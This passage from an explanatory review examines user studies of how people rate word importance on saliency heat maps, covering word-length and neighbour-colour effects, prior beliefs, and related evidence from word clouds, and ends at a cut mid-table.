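where $p(s \mid \ell)$ is the distribution of scores among words of that length. Suppose that a reader without distortion gives ratings of $g(s) = 2 + 4s$ on average, and that short words have an average score of 0.2 and long words one of 0.4. The average ratings will be 2.8 and 3.6. That is a difference of 0.8 points, more than the estimated distortion in the English experiment, although this reader responds only to the colour.

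Real saliency scores probably depend on the kind of word and its place in the text. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained models on a task that was impossible to learn. In one version, each input was a random sequence of 20 full stops and commas with a random label. Neither the positions nor the symbols carried any information, so an unbiased attribution method should pick each position, and each symbol, as the most important equally often.

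Kamp and colleagues tested six methods, including a version of SHAP, on two models and three artificial data sets, training each model ten times from different random starting points. In every combination, the methods' biases toward certain positions or tokens were stronger than random noise could explain. With ModernBERT, a recent model, the plain gradient method strongly favoured the start of the sequence. Integrated gradients was more even across positions but favoured full stops over commas.

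Kamp and colleagues did not test for word length, but they cite earlier research in which attribution methods differed in how much they favoured nouns, determiners and punctuation. Determiners such as "the" and punctuation marks are short, so a method that favours them will also tend to give shorter words higher scores. A tool that sums the scores of word pieces could have the opposite effect, by favouring words that the tokenizer splits into many pieces.

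The statistical models in both studies include the saliency score, so they compare words of different lengths at the same score. This separates the effect of length from the effect of the score as long as the data contain both short and long words at most scores. If nearly all the deep red words are long, the models have to extrapolate how people would have rated short ones in deep red.

#### Each word has only one colour

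With integrated gradients, a word such as "great" has the same score for everyone who sees the heat map of a given sentence. If they rate "great" highly, the reason could be its colour or something about the word that none of the ten factors captures.

The integrated-gradients results show a sign of this. Sentences differed significantly in how strongly ratings responded to colour (p < 0.0001), while there was no clear difference in the English experiment with random colours (p = 0.23). Ratings will seem to respond strongly to colour if the strongest colour in a sentence happens to fall on a word that people consider important anyway, and weakly if it falls on a comma.

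Sentiment is also harder to study, because scores from a sentiment model probably leave few emotional words pale. The p-value of 0.063 is therefore weak evidence that sentiment has no effect on real maps, especially as it comes from fewer than half as many ratings as in the English experiment.

#### Real scores are unevenly spread

A plot in Schuff's dissertation shows that the SHAP scores in the Wikipedia study, unlike the random scores, are not evenly spread. This may be one reason why the F for colour is only 18.9 in that study, compared with 580.9 for the same sentences with random scores. If most words have similar colours, colour can explain less of the difference between their ratings. The Wikipedia study also had fewer participants. The lower F doesn't mean that people paid less attention to the colours.

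### The five data sets side by side

The table shows the p-value for each factor in each of the five data sets, with values below 0.05 in bold. The rating counts are for ratings collected on heat maps, before exclusions.

| | English reviews, random | German facts, random | Wikipedia, random | English reviews, integrated gradients | Wikipedia, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 50 | 25 | 64 | 60 | 36 |
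| Ratings | 7,500 | 3,750 | 9,600 | 3,000 | 5,400 |
| Saliency score | **< 0.0001** | **< 0.0001** | **< 0.0001** | **< 0.0001** | **< 0.0001** |
| Word length | **< 0.0001** | **< 0.0001** | **< 0.0001** | **< 0.0001** | **< 0.0001** |
| Display index | **0.0001** | **< 0.0001** | **< 0.0001** | 0.26 | **< 0.0001** |
| Saliency rank | **< 0.0001** | 0.70 | 0.12 | **0.0002** | **0.002** |
| Grammatical role | 0.24 | **< 0.0001** | **< 0.0001** | 0.34 | **< 0.0001** |
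| Sentence length | **0.0001** | **0.0003** | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| Capitalisation | 0.16 | **0.0005** | **0.042** | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Word position | 0.79 | **0.0002** | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.19 |
| Word frequency | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.84 | **< 0.0001** | 0.64 |
| Sentiment polarity | **0.0065** | not tested | not reported | 0.063 | not reported |

Word length is the only factor besides colour that is significant in all five, with a p-value below 0.0001 each time.

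Display index is significant in four of the five. The exception, the integrated-gradients study, is a poor test of whether ratings drift when people look at real maps. Everyone saw the sentences in the same order, so a rise in ratings during the session is hard to distinguish from differences between the sentences. The statistical model also includes the order in which each person saw the three displays, which had a significant effect on heat-map ratings (p = 0.004) and may account for part of any trend over time. The SHAP study, where the drift is clear, suggests that ratings do drift with real maps.

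Grammatical role significantly affects the ratings in all three fact-checking data sets but in neither of the sentiment data sets. After the German study, Schuff and colleagues suggested that times, numbers and embedded clauses matter more for deciding whether something is true than whether a review is positive. The Wikipedia results fit this idea, but they would also fit the simpler explanation that encyclopaedia-style sentences have more varied grammar than short reviews. An experiment that used the same sentences for both tasks could distinguish between the two explanations.

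Saliency rank affects the ratings in three data sets and sentence length does in two, with no obvious pattern. Because rank correlates with the scores, the data sets that show no effect of rank may have too little data to detect one. The evidence for an effect of sentence length is weaker, since the largest data set shows no sign of one.

The evidence on capitalisation is weaker than Jacovi and colleagues' text suggests. They write that they reproduced the effect with both random and SHAP scores, but their table gives a p-value of 0.71 for SHAP. The SHAP table also seems to contain a copying error. Its row for how participants differ in their response to colour is identical to the one in the random-score table, although one study had 36 participants and the other 64. This doesn't affect the result for word length, which has different values in the two tables.

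Kamp and colleagues cite the Wikipedia study as showing that people's judgements depend on the position of highlighted words. In that study, a word's position in its sentence had no significant effect with either kind of score, but it mattered whether a neighbouring word was to its left or right.

### Repeats by other researchers

No other research group appears to have repeated these rating experiments between 2024 and 2026, though researchers have studied related questions. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) examines how the features and design of a saliency map affect people's judgements, but with images instead of text. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), participants rated how helpful they found different ways of highlighting words in medical documents, which does not show whether they read the highlights correctly. *Applied Explainability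 for Large Language Models* (2026) compares three methods without a formal user study and lists the human interpretation of highlighted words as a limitation.

All five data sets therefore come from one group, with Schuff and Jacovi as lead authors. The group asked the same question about one word at a time, on the same seven-point scale, and analysed the answers with the same type of statistical model. If any of these choices creates an apparent effect of word length, that effect would appear in all five. Asking people to rank all the words on a map, or to pick the most important one, might give a different result.

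Schuff, Jacovi and their colleagues have published their data and code, so others could check the analysis without recruiting new participants. A useful first step would be to fit a model in which the effect of word length can vary between people. That would show whether most people overrate medium-length words a little or a few people overrate them a lot.

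## How the colour of neighbouring words changes a word's rating

People read many words in groups. In a sentence about a company "headquartered in New York since its IPO", few readers would think of "York" separately from "New". Jacovi and colleagues use this sentence to introduce the question behind their Wikipedia study, which is whether the colour of "New" changes how important "York" seems to have been to the model.

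A developer could miss a fault in a model if one word's colour changes how important its neighbour seems. Suppose a fact-checking model relied on "New" and ignored "York", perhaps because it confuses places whose names start with "New". A faithful map would show "New" in deep red and "York" in white. If the red makes "York" seem important too, the developer may conclude that the model recognised the city.

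Jacovi and colleagues found that the colour of neighbouring words affects a word's rating. But the pattern differed between random colours and SHAP scores, so the evidence is weaker than for word length.

### How to identify a phrase

Jacovi and colleagues expected a neighbour to matter more if it forms a phrase with the rated word. They call two adjacent words a chunk if the pair passes both a grammatical and a statistical test.

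The grammatical test uses a parse tree, a diagram that groups the words of a sentence into phrases and those phrases into larger ones. Two adjacent words pass if they are directly under the same phrase in the tree. "New" and "York" pass because both are directly under the phrase "New York". "In" and "New" fail because "in" is directly under the larger phrase "in New York".

Pairs such as "the city" also pass this test, although the two words have no special connection. The statistical test therefore measures how strongly two words go together in seven million Wikipedia sentences. For "ice hockey", let $a$ be the number of times "ice" comes directly before "hockey", $b$ the number of times "ice" comes before some other word, $c$ the number of times some other word comes before "hockey", and $d$ the number of all other word pairs. The measure is

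$$\varphi^2 = \frac{(ad - bc)^2}{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)} \approx \frac{a}{a+b} \cdot \frac{a}{a+c}$$

The approximation holds because $d$ is far larger than the other counts. It is the share of occurrences of "ice" that come right before "hockey", multiplied by the share of occurrences of "hockey" that come right after "ice". If these shares were 30% and 60%, $\varphi^2$ would be about 0.18. For "the city", it would be close to 0, because "the" also comes before thousands of other words. Rare names such as "Udo Dirkschneider" get some of the highest values.

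A pair counted as a chunk only if it reached the 0.875 quantile of this measure, roughly the top eighth. The grammatical test was also needed, because "has been" and "is an" get high values too.

### Adding neighbours to the rating model

Jacovi and colleagues started from an ordinal GAMM with the same ten factors that Schuff and colleagues had used, apart from sentiment, for which they report no result. They then added the colours of the two neighbours to the word's expected position $\mu$ on the latent scale:

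$$\mu = \dots + f_{L}(s_L - s,\; s) + f_{R}(s_R - s,\; s)$$

Here $s$ is the score of the rated word, and $s_L$ and $s_R$ are the scores of its left and right neighbours. The functions $f_L$ and $f_R$ each have two versions, one for neighbours that form a chunk with the rated word and one for neighbours that don't, so the model has four new terms. When "York" is the rated word, the model uses the chunk version of $f_L$ for "New" and the non-chunk version of $f_R$ for "since".

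Each function depends on the rated word's own score and on the difference between that score and the neighbour's. A neighbour can therefore influence a medium pink word more than a deep red one.

The effect is called assimilation if a stronger colour on a neighbouring word raises the rating of a word whose own colour stays the same, and contrast if it lowers that rating.

### Results with random colours

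The table shows the results for the 64 participants who saw random colours.

| Neighbour | F | p | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, outside a chunk | 1.50 | 0.002 | Contrast |
| Right, outside a chunk | 0.47 | 0.049 | Contrast |
| Left, inside a chunk | 0.51 | 0.038 | Assimilation, for rated words scoring 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Right, inside a chunk | 0.00 | 0.578 | No clear effect |

In **assimilation**, a word's rating shifts toward the score of a neighbouring word. If "York" has a score of 0.5 on two maps, and "New" has a score of 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other, readers would tend to rate "York" higher on the map where "New" is darker. The effect does not seem to work in the other direction, as the colour of "York" makes no measurable difference to the rating of "New".

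**Contrast.** Now suppose the rated word is "since", again with a score of 0.5. Its left neighbour, "York", is not in the same phrase. People would tend to rate "since" lower next to a dark "York" than next to a pale one. The colour of "its", on the right, would have the same kind of effect, though the evidence for right neighbours is weaker.

The two effects can add up. "York" would get its highest ratings between a dark "New" and a pale "since".

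The contrast effect resembles the effect of saliency rank in the English reviews, where people rated a word higher if its colour was strong compared with the rest of the sentence. In a short review, the two neighbours make up a large part of the sentence, so some of the apparent effect of rank may have come from the neighbours, or some of their apparent effect from rank. The Wikipedia analysis has no terms for words two or three places away, so it can't show whether a neighbour produces more contrast than any other dark word nearby. It does include rank, which should account for some of the influence of more distant words.

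### The size of the effect

The published plots show each function as a surface, with contour lines labelled in units of the latent scale. For left neighbours outside a chunk, the labels run from 4.75 to 5.35, a range of 0.6. The range is about 0.3 for right neighbours outside a chunk and about 1.0 for left neighbours inside one.

Jacovi and colleagues do not report the thresholds between the ratings. If we use the thresholds from the English reviews, the three ranges correspond to about 0.3, 0.15 and 0.5 points on the seven-point scale. The thresholds would have to be very different to change the overall result. According to Schuff's dissertation, rating intervals in the two other experiments with published thresholds were between 1.3 and 2.1 units wide, so even a shift of 1.0 would be less than one full step.

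These figures compare the highest and lowest contour lines on each plot, so they are closer to the maximum effect than to a typical one. The axes also include combinations that cannot occur, such as a word with a score of 0.8 next to one scoring 0.5 higher. Some of the extreme values may lie in these regions, where the surface is entirely extrapolated.

A neighbour's colour therefore seems to affect a word's rating about as much as the word's length does. Both effects are small compared with the effect of the word's own colour.

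### A different pattern with SHAP scores

In the experiment with SHAP scores, only the right neighbour inside a chunk had a significant effect (p = 0.01), though it had shown no effect with random colours. The other p-values were 0.06 for right neighbours outside a chunk, 0.49 for left neighbours inside a chunk and 0.37 for left neighbours outside one.

The direction of the effect depended on the rated word's own colour. A pale "New" seemed more important next to a dark "York" (assimilation), while a medium pink "New" seemed less important (contrast).

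Jacovi and colleagues suggest that the patterns differ because the SHAP scores of adjacent words depend on each other. When the colours are random, the colour of "New" is unrelated to the colour of "York". But if a model's output rises only when both words are present, SHAP gives each word half the credit, and the two have the same colour. If this happens often, few maps will show a dark word next to a pale one in the same phrase, so the ratings will contain little information about how people respond to such pairs.

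Other ways of computing scores can also link adjacent words. *Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers* (2024) measures a word's importance by removing it from the text. Words in the same phrase as an important word sometimes got extra importance, probably because removing one word from a phrase leaves ungrammatical text. Some importance has therefore already spread between neighbouring words before anyone looks at the map, and assimilation would add to this effect.

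Adjacent words can also get similar scores because of their position. If an attribution method gives higher scores to words in certain parts of a text, a bias that Kamp and colleagues observed, unrelated neighbouring words in those parts could both score high.

Dependence between scores is a plausible explanation, but Jacovi and colleagues did not test it. There are at least two others. The SHAP experiment had 36 participants instead of 64, so it could easily have missed a small effect of left neighbours. Everyone also saw the same scores for a given sentence, so the chunks containing two very different colours were the same for all participants. The effect of right neighbours may therefore come from a handful of phrases whose first word seemed important, or unimportant, for reasons unrelated to colour.

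The contour lines for this effect run from 2 to 4.5, a much wider range than any in the random-colour experiment. The wider range is weak evidence of a larger effect, because SHAP scores are unevenly spread and parts of the surface must rest on very few ratings.

### How strong the evidence is

Across both experiments, Jacovi and colleagues tested eight neighbour effects, and four had p-values below 0.05. A common correction for multiple tests divides 0.05 by the number of tests, here giving a limit of about 0.006. Only the contrast effect from left neighbours outside a chunk, with random colours, had a p-value below this limit, and that effect did not appear with SHAP scores.

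Neighbours probably do have some influence on ratings, however. If they had none and the tests were independent, the probability of at least three p-values below 0.05 among the four tests with random colours would be about 1 in 2,000. It is much less certain which neighbours influence ratings and in which direction.

The definition of a chunk is another source of uncertainty. Jacovi and colleagues tried several collocation measures and cut-offs. They chose $\varphi^2$ with a cut-off of 0.875, partly because no other combination explained the ratings better and partly because the resulting chunks looked most sensible. Choosing a definition by how well it fits the ratings tends to make the p-values somewhat too low.

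The table shows the p-values they report for random colours with their preferred definition, a much looser cut-off, and a different collocation measure based on mutual information.

| Neighbour | $\varphi^2$, 0.875 | $\varphi^2$, 0.25 | Mutual information, 0.875 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, outside a chunk | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Right, outside a chunk | 0.049 | 0.021 | 0.048 |
| Left, inside a chunk | 0.038 | 0.015 | 0.082 |
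| Right, inside a chunk | 0.578 | 0.836 | 0.249 |

Changing the definition hardly affects the contrast from left neighbours but weakens assimilation. Assimilation is no longer significant with the mutual-information measure, and with a third measure, the Jaccard index, its contour lines cover a range of only 0.2 instead of 1.0. Jacovi and colleagues describe the patterns as similar in all settings, which is fair for the general shape of the surfaces but not for the size of the assimilation effect. These checks all use the same ratings, so they show how much the result depends on the analysis but not whether it would recur with new participants.

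Jacovi and colleagues also tested directly whether left and right neighbours have different effects, and whether chunks differ from other pairs. A direct test is needed because two effects do not necessarily differ when one is significant and the other is not. The team subtracted one surface from the other and found regions where the difference was significant. But a surface has many points, so a significant region somewhere on it may be more likely to arise by chance than a significant result in a single test.

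The evidence that a neighbour's influence depends on the rated word's own colour is less convincing. Jacovi and colleagues compared words scoring 0.75 with words scoring 0.25 and marked where the difference was significant. With random colours, the axis of this plot runs from 5.0 to 6.5. We would expect a difference of about 5 from the word's own colour alone, because the full colour range covers about 10 units in the English reviews. If the marking shows where the difference is not zero, as is usual for such plots, it would appear even if neighbours had no influence. Evidence for the dependence would have to show that the difference changes with the neighbour's colour.

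The effect of a neighbouring word's colour is hard to judge from the available ratings. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a word scoring 0.25 can have a neighbour at most 0.25 paler, and a word scoring 0.75 can have one at most 0.25 darker. Words with these two scores can therefore be compared at the same colour difference only where the neighbour's score is within 0.25 of the word's own.

The reported number of ratings is also inconsistent. The 64 participants gave 9,600 ratings, and the paper describes removing 1.8% as outliers and 11.7% because the word was the first or last in its sentence. That would leave about 8,300, but the paper gives 9,489. It should be possible to check which number is right in the published data.

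Jacovi and colleagues call their study a proof of existence, limited to English text, crowdworkers and coloured words. But they take the results as a reason to question whether explanations should continue to show importance word by word, and they point to methods that score whole phrases as one alternative. Another reason to use such methods, besides assimilation, is that a model may use a phrase as a unit.

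### Global and local processing

The terms assimilation and contrast come from social psychology. Schwarz and Bless (2007), in *Mental Construal Processes*, use them to describe the direction in which context influences an evaluation. According to their inclusion/exclusion model, people assimilate when they include information in the category they are judging, and contrast when they exclude it. On a heat map, a reader who thinks of "New York" as one thing might include the colour of "New" when judging "York", but treat "since" as separate and use its colour only for comparison.

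*The effect of global versus local processing styles on assimilation versus contrast* (2008), by Förster, Liberman and Kuschel, builds on this model by proposing that people tend to include information when they attend to the overall structure (global processing) and to exclude it when they attend to details (local processing). In five experiments, the researchers used perceptual tasks or thoughts about different times to put participants into one of these styles. Global processing led to assimilation in later judgements of people, and local processing led to contrast. For example, after encountering the idea of aggression, participants processing globally rated a person as more aggressive, while those processing locally rated the person as less aggressive.

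Jacovi and colleagues suggest that phrases such as "New York" may lead to global processing, and other neighbours to local processing. They did not test this idea, as they neither influenced nor measured how participants processed the sentences. They offer it as an explanation for only some of their observations.

Global processing also explains only part of the results. "New" and "York" belong to the same phrase whichever of them is the rated word, so it should produce assimilation in both directions. With random colours, assimilation appeared only from the left word to the right one. Jacovi and colleagues think reading direction may play a role, which seems plausible because a reader who reaches "York" has already read "New". But participants could look at the whole sentence for as long as they liked before answering. Repeating the experiment in Hebrew or Arabic, which people read from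 right to left, would test this idea.

The SHAP results are even harder to explain, because the same kind of neighbour produced assimilation for pale words and contrast for medium pink ones. Processing style could explain this only if readers process a phrase globally when its first word is pale and locally when it is medium pink. Without a separate measure of processing style, such an explanation could be made to fit almost any pattern of ratings after the fact.

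There are also doubts about the original theory. An attempt to replicate the first of the five experiments had failed, and the original authors objected that the participants had not picked up the idea of aggression. In *Many Labs 5*, Ijzerman, Ropovik and colleagues (2020) therefore repeated the experiment with both the earlier procedure and one revised to meet this objection. Teams from nine universities took part, and the final study included 1,460 participants. Neither procedure reproduced the original pattern of judgements.

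This failure makes the theory a poor basis for predicting how neighbouring words will affect ratings on other maps. It is not evidence against the heat-map ratings themselves, because "assimilation" and "contrast" can simply describe which way a rating moves. A more direct test would keep the colour of "York" fixed, vary only the colour of "New", and compare the ratings with those for pairs of unrelated words in the same colours.

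## What readers say they are doing, and theories of why they misjudge

Ratings can show that something besides colour influenced people, but not what they were thinking when they chose a number. Some participants explained their choice in the optional comment field. Schuff and colleagues published eight of these comments each from the English and German experiments.

### What participants wrote

Some participants rated a word by comparing its shade with those of other words. One participant gave "Best" a 2 in "Best Electrician in Florence" because it was light pink and other words were a deeper red. Another saw four levels of colour in "Absolutely amazing job !" and gave "Absolutely" a 3 because it seemed to be the third darkest.

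In one of the comments grouped as "own opinion", a participant gave the full stop in "Room was amazing ." a 3. They didn't see why it would be important, "even though the AI coded it as red color". So at least one person who gave a red punctuation mark a low rating had noticed the colour and overruled it. In another comment, a participant thought that "best", as the only word in its sentence, should be important, but gave it a 2 because the colour was so light.

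One reader rated a full stop 1 because it had "no color code around it at all". The scores were random, so an exact 0 would almost never occur, and the full stop very probably had a faint tint. Treating a faint colour as white matters little for one word, but with an additive method, ten words scoring 0.05 together contribute as much as one word scoring 0.5.

**Single words from a phrase.** One participant, who gave "it" a 7 in "took care of it", began their comment, "Now I understand the range of red colors better." They found "it" meaningless outside the phrase, but because the blanks between the words were not coloured, they concluded that the AI must be judging the word by itself.

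Most of the German comments are about what the participants thought should matter. One participant wrote that the AI rated a symbol too highly, and gave it a 2. Another gave a verb a 5, saying it gives the sentence its meaning.

Comments like these show that some people read the maps in a given way, but not how common that is. The English comments come from five of the 50 participants. The German ones come from three of 25, and one person wrote five of the eight. Schuff and colleagues mention many other German comments that mix in the participant's own opinion, but give no count. People may also comment mainly when a map puzzles them.

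People also do not always describe their own reasoning accurately. The participant who chose 3 for the third-darkest word probably did not follow that rule throughout, since it would give the darkest word a 1.

None of the 16 comments mentions word length. This isn't surprising, because nobody would notice a shift of a third of a point in a single rating. But it means the comments can't explain the most consistent distortion.

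### Three ways to mix in one's own opinion

Schuff and colleagues explain the effect of sentiment by attribute substitution, in which people answer an easier question in place of a hard one. When participants are asked what was important to the model, they partly answer what would be important to them if they were classifying the review.

It is unclear why readers would do this when the colour already gives the answer. Perhaps they distrust the colour, or find it hard to turn a shade into a number. They can't be ignoring the colour entirely, because it had by far the strongest effect on their ratings.

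Partial substitution could work in two ways. Suppose someone would give a red full stop a 6 from its colour and a 1 from their own opinion. If they ignore the colour one time in five, their average rating is

$$0.8 \times 6 + 0.2 \times 1 = 5$$

A second person who always gives the colour four times as much weight as their opinion also averages 5, but their ratings are all 5s, while the first person's are a mixture of 6s and 1s. The participant who gave the red full stop a 3 seems to have compromised, which fits the second pattern better.

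**Belief bias** is the tendency to judge a statement by whether it seems believable instead of by the logic behind it. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, illustrate it with two arguments. If all cats are animals and no animals can fly, then no cats can fly. If all birds are animals and no animals can fly, then no birds can fly. Both are logically valid, but people more often call the second one invalid. Someone reading a heat map might similarly find it unbelievable that a full stop determined whether a model rated a review as positive.

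**Anthropomorphism** means understanding the model as if it were a person. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues write in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) that people may make sense of an AI system's behaviour by imagining what they would have done in its place. They cite a study by Ehsan and colleagues in which even computer-science students on an AI curriculum attributed human-like thinking to AI systems, as did people without that background.

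People who use anthropomorphic language don't always misread the heat map. A participant in the English experiment wrote that the AI "probably didn't even notice the last name", and gave the name a 1. Schuff and colleagues list this among the comments on very light colours, so the rating roughly matched the colour.

All three theories predict low ratings for a red full stop and high ratings for "amazing", so the effect of sentiment doesn't favour any one of them. Researchers could separate them by telling half of the participants that the model relies heavily on punctuation. If low ratings for full stops reflect beliefs about the model, this group's ratings should rise. The ratings should stay low if participants are instead rating how much a full stop matters to them.

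One of the German comments describes a punctuation mark as only a grammatical sign, with little or no relevance for AI. This comment is more consistent with a belief about the model than with attribute substitution.

### Experiments on readers' prior beliefs

A year before the heat-map experiments appeared, González and colleagues tested how prior beliefs affect the use of highlighted text. In their first experiment, 123 crowdworkers read questions and short Wikipedia passages and tried to predict a model's answers. One model usually answered correctly. The researchers had trained the other to look for the last word of the question in the passage and give its first occurrence as the answer.

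Some participants saw only the text, while others also saw the ten highest-scoring words highlighted, with scores computed by either integrated gradients or plain gradients. After each question, everyone saw the model's actual answer. The table excludes each person's first 15 questions, which González and colleagues treated as practice.

| | Predicted the good model's answer | Predicted the odd model's answer | Gave the correct answer instead of predicting the odd model's |
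|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 45% | 16% | 48% |
| Integrated gradients | 84% | 58% | 22% |
| Plain gradients | 79% | 69% | 6% |

Without highlights, participants gave the correct answer three times as often as the odd model's answer, even after seeing many of its real answers. Highlights greatly reduced this tendency. Integrated gradients helped more than plain gradients with the good model but less with the odd one, so a study that used only the good model would have favoured the method that helped less when the model behaved unexpectedly.

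Without highlights, at least 36% of the predictions for the odd model matched neither its answer nor the correct one, so some participants may have been guessing rather than relying on prior beliefs. The highlights may have helped simply by marking the model's answer, which would let someone predict it without understanding why the model chose it.

In the second experiment, 48 participants saw highlights from two models side by side and chose the model they thought would perform better. When one model was good and the other followed the odd rule, they chose correctly 95% of the time with integrated gradients and 89% with plain gradients. When the good model was paired with a mediocre one, accuracy was 85% with plain gradients but fell to 52%, about chance, with integrated gradients.

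González and colleagues also asked participants how the worse model would fail. For the harder comparison, participants complained in half of their answers about integrated gradients that the highlighted words were irrelevant, compared with about 15% for plain gradients. But González and colleagues point out that integrated gradients may still have been more faithful to the models. If so, participants dismissed accurate highlights because they looked wrong, much as the participant in the heat-map experiment dismissed the red full stop.

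A later study tested a more precise theory, though with images. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people first assume an AI would decide as they would, then compare its saliency map with the map they would have drawn themselves. If $x$ is the image, $e$ the map and $c$ a possible classification, the theory can be written as

$$P(c \mid e, x) \propto p(e \mid c, x)\, P(c \mid x)$$

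$P(c \mid x)$ is how likely people think the classification $c$ is before they see a map. The other factor, $p(e \mid c, x)$, is large if the map resembles one people would draw to justify $c$, and falls exponentially as the resemblance decreases.

Yang and colleagues measured these parts separately. Participants guessed which of two labels an AI had given to each of 89 images, 59 of which it had misclassified. One group saw saliency maps and another did not. Other participants outlined the regions they considered important for a given label. The theory's predictions for each image correlated strongly with the guesses of the group that saw the maps (0.86, where 1 is a perfect match in rank order).

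This is good evidence that people interpret saliency maps through their own expectations, but it concerns what they think the AI decided, not how important they think one part of the input was. A map with a red full stop looks nothing like one most people would draw for a positive or negative review, so under this theory the red full stop should tell them little about the decision. That doesn't settle whether they would also rate the full stop as unimportant.

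The same method could improve the heat-map experiments. Schuff and colleagues could ask each person which words matter in a review before showing any colours, instead of relying on a sentiment dictionary. They expect these beliefs to differ between people, so measuring them individually might reveal a stronger effect than the dictionary did.

### Marked text as a deliberate choice

People mark text for a purpose, such as summarising it, remembering a definition, or returning later to something unclear. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that readers also look for a purpose behind a model's highlights. They compare this to an experiment by Heider and Simmel in which people attributed emotions and intentions to moving shapes.

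Jacovi and Goldberg describe two purposes that readers could reasonably assume:

- **A summary.** The model picked out the important words first and then based its decision on them, so the marked words contain everything it needed.
- **Evidence.** The model made its decision first and then marked words that support it. Other words may have mattered too.

Whether readers see the highlights as a summary or as evidence matters most for unmarked words. A reader who sees a summary would conclude that an unmarked word played no part in the decision, while one who sees evidence would allow that it may have. An additive heat map is neither, because a pale word in it accounts for a small share of the model's output. Treating a faint colour as no colour would make sense to a reader who sees the map as a summary.

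Jacovi and Goldberg's argument was about models that first select some words and then predict from those words alone. They showed that the selection may carry information that no reader would look for. They trained a separate classifier to predict such a model's decision from the pattern of marked and unmarked positions, without seeing any words. On a sentiment task with two possible answers, where random guessing would give 50%, the classifier scored 60% and 63% for two highlighting methods. Nothing in the models' design prevented them from using the pattern, though this result doesn't prove that they did.

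The participant who puzzled over "it" seems to have read a heat map this way. The blanks were white because of how the researchers designed the display, but the participant took them as a clue to how the AI judges words.

There is no direct evidence of how often readers assume either purpose. Researchers could show two groups the same map and describe it as a summary to one and as evidence to the other. If the argument is right, the first group should rate pale words lower than the second group does.

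Jacovi and Goldberg's remedy is to design explanations so that what the model does matches the purpose readers assume. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) calls readers' attribution of purpose a double-edged sword, because it can make an explanation more plausible without making it more faithful.

### Judging colours without a fixed scale

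Schuff and colleagues suggest that readers have no fixed reference point for colour. If so, readers may treat the darkest word they can see as the top of the scale. This could explain why the same shade gets different ratings in different sentences, which readers' opinions about words can't explain.

This would explain the effects of both saliency rank and sentence length. With random scores, the highest score in a sentence of $n$ words is on average

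$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

The typical maximum score is 0.75 in a three-word sentence and 0.94 in a 15-word sentence. A score of 0.5 is therefore two thirds of that maximum in the short sentence, but only slightly more than half in the long one.

The theory may also explain why rank had no clear effect in the German and Wikipedia experiments with random colours. Their sentences were longer than the English reviews, so most maps contained a strong red. Rank did matter when Jacovi and colleagues showed SHAP scores on the same Wikipedia sentences. They divided the scores in all sentences by the same number, so many maps probably had no strong red. However, this explanation was made after the fact, and it fits the German effect of sentence length less well, because the typical maximum colour strength changes little once a sentence has more than about ten words.

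A related theory is that people become familiar with the range of reds during the session, as the comment about "it" suggests. This would explain why ratings change over time, but to explain why they rise, Schuff and colleagues have to assume that people start cautiously. Showing participants the palest and darkest reds before the first sentence would test both theories. If ratings still rose during the session, something else would have to be the cause.

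### Which theories predict an effect of word length?

| Theory | Effects it could explain | Should longer words get higher ratings? |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute substitution, belief bias, anthropomorphism | Sentiment, grammatical role | Only if they seem more meaningful |
| No fixed reference point for colour | Saliency rank, sentence length | No |
| Growing familiarity with the colours | Display index | No |
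| Larger coloured area | Word length | Yes |

The heat maps alone can't rule out the theories that readers mix in their own opinions. Longer words tend to carry more meaning, so a reader who did this would tend to rate them higher. The factors in the statistical analysis capture meaning only roughly.

The study with integrated gradients provides better evidence because Schuff and colleagues also showed the scores as bars, separate from the text. The sentences were the same, so any effect of the words' meaning should have remained, but word length had no measurable effect on the ratings of bars (p = 0.38). This suggests that the word-length effect comes from how heat maps look, not from readers' opinions about long words.

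Word frequency, by contrast, still had a significant effect with bars (p < 0.0001), as we would expect if the effect reflects what people think of the words themselves.

Rank also affected how readers judged bars (p < 0.0001), even though the top and bottom of the drawing area mark 1 and 0 and so gave them a fixed scale. This is evidence against the theory that readers misjudge saliency because they lack reference points. They may compare words with one another even when they don't need to.

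Made-up words would test the word-length effect more directly. González and colleagues recommend fictitious subject matter to stop participants from relying on what they already believe. A heat map could show invented words of different lengths, such as "blick" and "blickerdane", in the same shade of red. If people still rated the longer word higher, its meaning could not be the reason.

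## Evidence from word clouds and colour perception

Schuff and colleagues think ratings rise with word length because longer words have a larger coloured area. But the rating experiments did not vary area separately from length, so they can't show which one matters.

A larger area could raise a rating in two ways. A wide patch might look more saturated than a narrow patch of the same red, and readers would then be reporting what they see. Or the patches might look equally red, but readers might take the total amount of red as a sign of importance.

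### Coloured backgrounds and counting

Correll, Alexander and Gleicher (2013), in *Quantity estimation in visualizations of tagged text*, studied displays that look much like heat maps, where the colour behind a word shows its category. People estimated how many words belonged to each category, for example what share of a passage was orange and what share purple. Their accuracy dropped sharply when one colour marked more words but the other covered more area.

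Correll's (2015) dissertation, *Improving Visual Statistics*, describes a correction for this bias. If the purple words cover too little area for their number, the software spreads out their letters until the area matches. People's estimates improved significantly with this correction.

So people do confuse the coloured area behind words with the number of words. Counting dozens of words at a glance is hard, though, which makes area a tempting substitute. A heat-map reader judging the shade of a single word has less need for a substitute.

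### Word length and font size

A word cloud prints a text's more frequent words in a larger font. Designers have long worried that longer words look more frequent than they are, because they take up more space. Alexander, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Perceptual Biases in Font Size as a Data Encoding*, tested this with 301 participants in twelve experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and another 38 in two further experiments.

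In most of the experiments, participants saw a word cloud with two words in a darker grey among 40 others, and clicked on whichever of the two had the larger font. A tutorial had explained that font size is not the same as the space a word takes up. The table shows how often participants chose correctly at the smallest difference in font size, usually 5%. In the "conflict" column, the word with the larger font was the shorter, narrower or lower one.

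| What differed besides font size | Participants | Agreement | No difference | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
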